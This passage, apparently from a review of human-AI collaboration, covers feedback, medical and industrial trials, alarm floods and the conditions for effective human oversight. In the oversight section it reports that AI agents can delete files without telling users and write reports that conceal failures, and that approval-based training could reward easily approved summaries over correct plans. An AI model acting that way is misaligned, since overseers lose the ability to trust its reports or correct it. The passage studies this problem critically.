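In most of these experiments, people had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed how the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis treated their participants. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the right answers, in any condition.

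Feedback should help, on the reasoning of Peng and colleagues, because it is how a person learns which party tends to be right in which disagreements. The results fit this best where participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer:

| Pair compared with the better of the two | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

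An explanation may sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and someone who never learns the outcome can't tell which explanations to believe. This could be why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 results. But the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate comes from just 24 effects. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

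The comparison is also correlational. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each feature from the 2024 analysis in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That rules out some simple explanations, but an experiment that varies the feedback would provide much better evidence.

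In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to agree with a more accurate AI over time if they had useful signals to learn from. Learning only to agree improves the pair's score, but at best to the AI's own level. To achieve synergy, the person has to learn where the AI fails.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A radiologist may not learn that she missed a cancer for two years, if ever. Even prompt feedback may not be enough, since the physicians in the drug-label experiment received it and still believed the labels.

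### Physicians with a chatbot

Two medical trials organised the work very differently. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 US physicians in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also consult GPT-4 as they liked.

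Physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference of 2 points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

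By these scores, the trial found no clear augmentation, let alone synergy. As Sánchez notes, the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The 92% score is also uncertain because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. GPT-4's advantage over physicians working without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. Selecting and summarising the relevant facts is a large part of diagnosis, and clinicians had already done this for every case.

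Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains some of the gap. They had refined their prompt over several attempts, while many of the physicians had hardly used a chatbot before. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

Access to the same model did help with another task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. According to a later review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Perhaps suggestions are more useful for deciding what to do next than for naming the disease, but the extra time might also have helped.

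### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The protocol for the Swedish MASAI trial specified in advance how radiologists would use the AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still decided whom to call back.

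*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round (or within two years).

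| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI group would not have over 20% more interval cancers than the other group, and the result narrowly met that goal. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

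The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening finds. It rises if fewer cancers appear between rounds, but also if screening finds more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later round or never caused harm. The panel takes the more favourable view because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

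MASAI can't establish synergy because it had no AI-only group. It shows that one or two radiologists with AI did at least as well as two without it, with much less work. It also can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers while making them less careful elsewhere, as in the eye-tracking study, but the trial measured only the overall result.

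The two trials don't establish that sorting cases works and chatting about them doesn't, because they differ in too many other ways. One used single-task software on real patients and counted cancers, while the other used a general chatbot on six written cases and scored reasoning. Still, the screening arrangement required less judgement about the AI. Radiologists didn't have to decide when to consult it or how to phrase a question, and the hospital didn't rely on them to work out which images needed a second reader.

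Other researchers have kept the readers independent of the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The study found this better than the conventional arrangement. It doesn't reduce the amount of reading, but the radiologists can't miss a cancer simply because the AI failed to mark it.

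### The person's role as AI improves

Suppose the AI system in the worked example improves from 85 to 95 correct answers while the doctor stays at 80. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 76 cases, only the AI in 19, only the doctor in 4, and neither in 1. To beat the AI, the pair now has to pick the right party in more than 83% of disagreements, and even perfect choices would add only four correct answers. Before the improvement, the doctor overruled the AI eight times and was right five times. Now the doctor could be right in at most four of eight overrulings, so the pair could at best match the AI.

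She would need to overrule it less often and for better reasons. Looking at the same image again is a weak reason if the AI already reads such images better than she does. A fact the AI system doesn't have is a much stronger one, such as something the patient has just told her. This is an advantage only while it lasts, because developers can give later systems the patient's history as well. (Factory inspectors have similar knowledge of their own machines and materials.)

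Synergy can disappear even as patients get better care. If a better AI system raises the pair from 87 to 93 correct diagnoses per hundred, more patients benefit, even though the AI alone would now get 95 right. The hospital would be giving up two correct diagnoses per hundred to keep the decision with the doctor. It may have good reasons. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging such systems on more than accuracy, including whether people keep their autonomy and whether anyone can trace who contributed what. But a hospital should know how much accuracy it is giving up, which requires testing the AI alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together. The results could change with each new version of the software.

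Dividing the cases makes better use of people than asking them to check everything equally, but mistakes still occur in the cases that get less attention. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but for interval cancers, which screening had missed, it stayed at about 45%. More than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader. Removing that reader too would save more work, but the hospital would stop collecting the disagreements that show where the software fails. Having radiologists read a random sample of the low-scoring images would preserve some of that information.

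## Local knowledge: evidence from factories and process plants

Operators who work beside machines often have local knowledge, which is what they have learned from contact with the process and the AI system has no data on, such as which conveyor rattles before it jams. This knowledge can give them a good reason to overrule the system.

### From the pulp to the screen

Computers changed how operators came into contact with their materials long before AI systems began inspecting products. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* describes how pulp mill operators had to monitor a computer instead of checking the pulp firsthand. The work became cleaner and safer, but the skills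 operators had built up over years suddenly seemed unnecessary.

An operator who squeezes a handful of pulp can feel how wet it is. At a terminal he sees a number, and he has to learn what it measures, where the sensor sits and how the pulp would feel at that value. Zuboff called the older work action-centered because it relied on physical cues and on what workers told one another. She called the new work intellective, meaning that workers spend most of the day turning raw data on a screen into useful knowledge (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

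Some workers ended up dependent on a computer they didn't trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. Both reactions are understandable, because an operator who can no longer compare the reading with the pulp has little else to judge it by. Radiologists now make similar errors with AI advice.

Zuboff expected intellective work to replace action-centered work in the efficient company of the future. This seems only partly right. A screen can show changes nobody could feel, such as a slow drift over twelve hours, but engineers choose what the sensors measure. Only someone near the machine can notice what they leave out.

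### A fact, a skill or a habit

Suppose a model recommends a higher temperature for a pulp dryer and the operator refuses. She may have local knowledge that a technician moved the moisture sensor this morning without recording it, so the reading is wrong. She may know from general expertise that too much heat weakens the fibres. Anyone trained in the trade knows this, and engineers can build it into the model. Or she may refuse only out of habit, because she has always run the dryer at the lower temperature.

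The plant's records would show the same refusal in all three cases. The operator may not be sure of her reason either, because people who learn a process by sound and touch often can't explain what they noticed. A manager could still look for a pattern afterwards. Refusals based on local knowledge should cluster around unusual circumstances and turn out better than the model's recommendation, while refusals out of habit will probably occur in any circumstances and do no better than chance.

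Whether knowledge is local depends on what information the model receives. If the mill starts logging every sensor move and feeds the log to the software, the operator loses her advantage over it. Local knowledge can also go out of date, for instance if the technician puts the sensor back at lunchtime without telling her.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Factory workers may use their own knowledge better when they can see what an AI system is reacting to. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The final sample was 48 workers from one shift, with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing or wrong component.

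Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI system's quality score for the image, from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes, but not how often it did. One randomly chosen group of workers also got a heatmap marking where the system suspected a defect. Both groups saw the same scores.

The researchers then ran a parallel experiment online in early 2024, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards (or clear X-rays) that people classified correctly and the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that they classified correctly. Someone who approved everything would score 50%.

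| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boards: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Boards: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Boards: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Boards: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| X-rays: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
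| X-rays: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers without slowing them down. Workers with and without heatmaps took about five seconds per image, and 73.1% of those with heatmaps did better than the AI system alone.

Most of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer of the AI system's correct predictions. The system's rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. Workers with only the score corrected about four of those five mistakes on average, but they also overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, so they would have done better by copying the system. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all five mistakes and overruled only about three correct predictions.

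Senoner and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge can help people find a system's errors. They note that dust or a change of light can cause a wrong prediction, and a worker who sees that the heatmap has marked a speck of dust can dismiss the error at once. But they also gave the task to people with no experience of the boards, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The heatmap raised these people's balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and the factory workers' by 7.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

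This experiment shows that heatmaps make checking easier, but it provides little evidence about local knowledge, because anyone can compare a marked spot with a picture of a perfect board. The workers judged photographs and couldn't pick up a board or look at the machine that made it. A test of local knowledge would have to include errors that only someone familiar with that production line could recognise.

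The results for the radiologists were more mixed. Those with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions, and they overruled a smaller share of the wrong predictions. The researchers' general claim that explanations make experts more likely to overrule mistakes therefore holds only for the factory. The system was again wrong about just five images, so we can't infer much about other kinds of error from either result on overruling. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the shadow. The heatmap shows her where to look, but she still has to judge what she sees there.

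Counting every image equally, the AI system was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays, and radiologists with heatmaps about 40. But the system missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average, so its higher overall accuracy doesn't mean the hospital should prefer it.

The Siemens experiment is weaker evidence about AI at work than the Swedish screening trial, which compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening in practice. Every participant at Siemens had the AI system's score, so the experiment can't establish synergy or even show that the score helped. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, which may have kept them alert.

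### Which overrides carry information

Field studies can show what people do with a system over months of ordinary work. In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells packing workers which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these deviations slowed packing overall.

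Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the plan. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. She might know, for example, that a padded coat will squash into a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. In a complexity deviation, she can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because six awkward items fit the box in only one arrangement and a larger box is less trouble. Only information deviations draw on local knowledge about the goods.

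Complexity deviations are still useful to the company because they show that its plan is too hard to carry out. Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched to larger boxes for 23.8% of these packages under the new algorithm and 29.5% under the old one. Average packing time for these packages also fell, by 4.5%. The drop in switching alone would be weak evidence that the new instructions were better, because a company can always reduce overrides by telling workers to do what they were going to do anyway.

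Shop managers seem to override algorithms for a wider range of reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment on a system that recommends when to order stock and how much. Managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. The researchers attribute such behaviour to bias, which is plausible, though a manager who delays an order may also know that the stockroom is full. To distinguish between these explanations, one would have to compare the results of the overrides with what was happening in the stores at the time.

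*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of another large retailer, found that managers improved on the model's forecasts by overriding it selectively when there was little historical data or the environment was very uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when other people put pressure on them or their incentives rewarded the wrong decision. The first finding fits the definition of local knowledge well, since a person's extra facts should matter most where the model has the least to learn from. The second suggests that factories should check who benefits from an override. A supervisor who overrules a quality alarm an hour before a delivery deadline may know that the sensor is faulty, or may just want the lorry to leave on time.

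A company can measure the value of overrides by blocking some and allowing others. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with human changes to algorithmic prices, in an experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked only changes that another algorithm predicted would do worse than the rest, so their results don't measure the value of a typical override. A factory could use the same method for box sizes or the order of jobs, but it could hardly block an operator from shutting down a reactor.

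### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Local knowledge also helps little when an operator has no time to think. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike upset the processes at Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion that followed. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion.

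During those hours, liquid was building up in a knock-out vessel, which separates liquid from gas. Several operators failed to recognise this, and the vessel eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a page by a former HSE inspector. Most of the 2,040 alarms were shown as "high" priority, although many only gave information, and nothing set the safety-critical ones apart.

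The inspector divides the response to an alarm into four steps: detecting it, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do, and doing it. An operator can silence an alarm in 2.4 seconds, but that isn't long enough to consider how it relates to the previous one. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process respond. At that rate, 275 alarms would take about 46 hours.

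In an alarm flood, every alarm can be correct, whereas many sepsis alerts are false. One blocked pipe may raise the pressure behind it, reduce the flow beyond it and change the temperature somewhere else, and each change sets off its own alarm. Making each alarm more accurate would not help, because the operator already has plenty of data but no time to find the frame that connects them.

The alarm flood was only one of the causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed. Staff had also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The false valve reading could have misled an operator even when there were few alarms. Somebody standing beside the valve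 might have noticed that it was shut. HSE warns that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant when companies move control to a central room.

After the explosion, HSE recommended that safety-critical alarms stand out from the others, that operators get no more alarms than they can monitor, and that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on their response. In 1999, with HSE's support, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published the first edition of EEMUA 191, now the leading guide to alarm systems. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

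The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance, which draws on EEMUA 191 and on American and international standards, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in alarm flood, and only about 5% of its alarms should have the highest priority.

These limits are hard to meet. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators normally received at least three or four hundred alarms a day, and investigators of one incident counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. One alarm every ten minutes would be 72 in a shift of that length. A plant could also meet the target by removing alarms that matter, so somebody has to review each alarm and decide what the operator should do about it. Human Factors 101 says a signal should not be an alarm if the operator has nothing to do in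 response. The IChemE Safety Centre also wants operators to take part in the review, since they know which alarms they have learned to ignore.

### AI in fault diagnosis and maintenance

Software that had learned which alarms tend to occur together could show an operator one probable fault instead of 275 messages. At Milford Haven this might have given the two operators time to think. But if the software relied on the valve's signal, its diagnosis would have started from the same false premise as theirs. A better model might have detected that the signal was inconsistent with the rising liquid. The operators would have needed to see which signals the diagnosis relied on, so that they could send somebody to check the valve.

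In *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, Hao, Demir and Eyers (2025) conducted 28 interviews at nine firms known for adopting AI to study how people work with it in operations and supply chains. They found that AI contributed speed, scale and pattern recognition in routine work, while people supplied contextual judgement, ethical oversight and strategic interpretation, especially in uncertain situations. This agrees with the retail forecasting research, but it is weaker evidence because the interviewees described their own work, whereas the medical experiments in earlier sections scored people's decisions against known answers.

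Hao and colleagues chose firms with a reputation for using AI well, and interviewed operations managers, data scientists and algorithm engineers. These people can explain how a firm intends to combine human judgement with AI, but machine operators might give a different account of how often they are asked for their judgement.

In maintenance, a model's missed faults are also harder to discover than its false alarms. Suppose a model uses vibration and temperature readings to predict which pumps will fail. When it flags a pump, a fitter opens it and finds out whether the model was right. The pumps it doesn't flag stay closed, so the plant may learn of a mistake only when one breaks down. If a fitter thinks an unflagged pump sounds wrong, her doubt is one of the few reasons anyone has to open it. The plant could record what she heard and found, and compare her success rate with the model's.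 If she is right often enough, it may be worth putting a microphone on the pump so that the model can use the sound too.

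## Human oversight as a safeguard: the argument and its premises

A fitter who opens a pump because it sounds wrong, although the model hasn't flagged it, is doing what organisations hope every human reviewer will do. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system in order to detect and correct its errors or malfunctions. People who call it a safeguard rarely write out their argument in full. It needs five premises:

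1. The reviewer has the evidence to see that an output is wrong.
2. She notices the error.
3. She has the time and the authority to act.
4. She then does the right thing.
5. Her wrong corrections do less harm than her right ones do good.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, has similar requirements. Errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. The framework also covers the risks that people add when they intervene.

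The first four premises multiply. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer has enough evidence to see 90% of the errors, notices 60% of those, has the time and authority to act on 80% of what she notices, and gets 90% of her corrections right. None of these figures sounds bad, but together they come to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 39%, so she fixes about 19 of the 50 errors. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she spoils 19, and the review has achieved nothing. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

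error rate × share of errors fixed > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs spoiled

If the system improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer will fix about four, and her review will add errors overall if she spoils more than about four of the other 990. Even then, the review may be worthwhile if the errors she fixes are much more harmful than the ones she introduces.

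### Evidence of the error

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators lacked the evidence they needed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. With those instruments, operators with better judgement could have made the same mistake.

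People who supervise AI agents also depend on what the system displays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews earlier research, points out that agents can delete files without notifying the user and write reports that conceal a failure. The raw log of an agent's actions may reveal the problem, but it is long and hard to follow, and most people will read the report instead.

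More explanation doesn't always help. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, but the factory workers at Siemens did better with heatmaps. A Stanford analysis, summarised by Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, may reconcile these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to check. A marked spot on a circuit board is easy to check, while a page of an agent's reasoning usually isn't.

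### Noticing a system that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system breaks down. They used heart recordings, which let physicians hear the evidence directly. Between October 2023 and May 2024 they recruited 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians.

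Each participant classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited the advice so that it got worse after every ten sounds. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

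| Sounds | AI right | Normal sounds it called abnormal | Abnormal sounds it called normal | Disagreements to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 21–30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The last column is calculated rather than taken from the experiment. It shows how often a hypothetical physician would disagree with the system if she were right about 80% of the sounds on her own and her errors were independent of the system's.

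With the advice, participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Half had to classify each sound before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly. This group had the same mismatched sounds and traces before and after seeing the advice, so the advice probably reduced accuracy more than the mismatch did, though the comparison is based on only 24 people.

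After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said so. These figures would be easier to interpret if another group had used a system that stayed reliable, because some people may report a decline when there isn't one.

The invented physician's disagreements with the system would have risen from about three in ten to eight in ten. That would have been a good clue, but a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led them to question themselves rather than the AI. This was reasonable at the start but much less so by the end, when a participant who was doing fairly well alone would have disagreed with the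 system most of the time.

Answering before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing, didn't protect people either. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who answered first scored lower on the last ten sounds (52%) than those who saw the advice before listening (65%).

Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. The participants did one isolated task in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Reliability fell quickly and in the same order for everyone, so the researchers can't rule out an effect of the order. They also can't separate the effect of the final collapse in reliability from that of the mismatched traces. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and tiredness and time pressure would probably make them harder to catch. Over a third of the participants were still students, although experience made no difference to the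 results. The age of the data matters less than usual because the researchers controlled the advice, so a newer model would not have changed it.

They propose two criteria for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. On the first ten sounds, the participants scored below the AI's 90%. On the other thirty, they beat the AI but scored below the unaided answers. Beating the AI is very easy when it is always wrong, since anyone who sometimes disagrees with it will succeed. For a malfunctioning system, the comparison with the unaided person is more useful because it shows whether the patient would have been better off with the system switched off.

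In one respect the experiment was easier than real oversight, because half the sounds in every block were abnormal and the AI was soon making errors every few minutes. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has to find one wrong output among a hundred faces a similar problem, although the study tested rare objects rather than rare machine errors. If the same effect holds there, improving the AI could reduce the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, as well as the number of errors it makes.

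### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose someone has to approve 400 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each action. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 actions and has no time for the other 304.

Software companies already face this problem. Programmers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not reach its target until the tenth month.

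By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Their total number had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

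The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention, so they approved the extra pull requests without comment. A good change may need no comment, but a silent approval leaves no evidence that anyone read the code.

The company cut human review substantially, but the revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. These results count against the view that human review was preventing many faults.

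He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out harm to quality. Reverts are a short-term measure that misses many defects and outages and doesn't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. A rise in the total number of pull requests can also hide a rise in the number of reverts. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on its AI budget and many new projects, so the same loss of review might do more damage elsewhere.

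Findings differ in other studies on how much extra work AI-written code makes for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds when it compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The results may differ because AI-written changes tend to be larger. Either way, reviewers don't seem to save time when AI wrote the code.

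The person who approves an AI agent's actions is often the person who wants the work done. Mitchell and colleagues think this double role, together with a stream of permission requests, leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using such shortcuts because they save a lot of time and usually work.

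Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate an agent on users' approvals, an approval will count as a success even when a tired user has accepted a confident summary without checking it. Training could then favour summaries that are easy to approve over plans that are right. They present no data showing that this has happened, but it could happen wherever what users approve differs from what is correct. People eventually learned to use search engines with suitable caution, but Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison because a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes.

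### Who can act, and who gets the blame

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. Causal power means she can change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to see what to do. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk.

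An overseer can have a formal right to intervene and still lack causal power. A stop button may not work, or a workplace may routinely ignore what the overseer does. Melissa Beebe, who needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, had limited causal power. Overseers also need time to act, since nobody can use an override that is available only for a split second.

An overseer may lack the right intentions without being malicious. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a manager must both invite the best candidates to a job interview and guard against unfair recommendations from the software, and these duties may conflict. Accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report every time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid justifying herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the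 four conditions, suggests that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the job itself is motivating and satisfying, which employers can influence.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. An organisation therefore can't fairly hold a reviewer responsible for an error she had no means of seeing.

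In practice, people do get blamed for failures they had only limited control over, and Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The person takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. After Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the regulators who overlooked poor maintenance.

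Elish opens her article with a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, four years after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The blame is less clearly misplaced here, because the driver could see the road and had a brake, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. But the board also criticised Uber's safety practices, and Sterz and colleagues give supervising self-driving vehicles as an example of a job that could be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The driver and Uber can both be responsible, and the four conditions at least let us ask what each could have known and done.

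### When the reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still correct the wrong things, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they switched off pumps that would have helped. Green argues that this is a general problem with human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms from around the world and found three approaches: restricting decisions that are "solely" automated, requiring that people keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

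An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output, and Green argues that giving that person real discretion may not improve the decisions either. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of these judges may have had facts that the algorithm lacked, but that would not easily explain the racial disparity.

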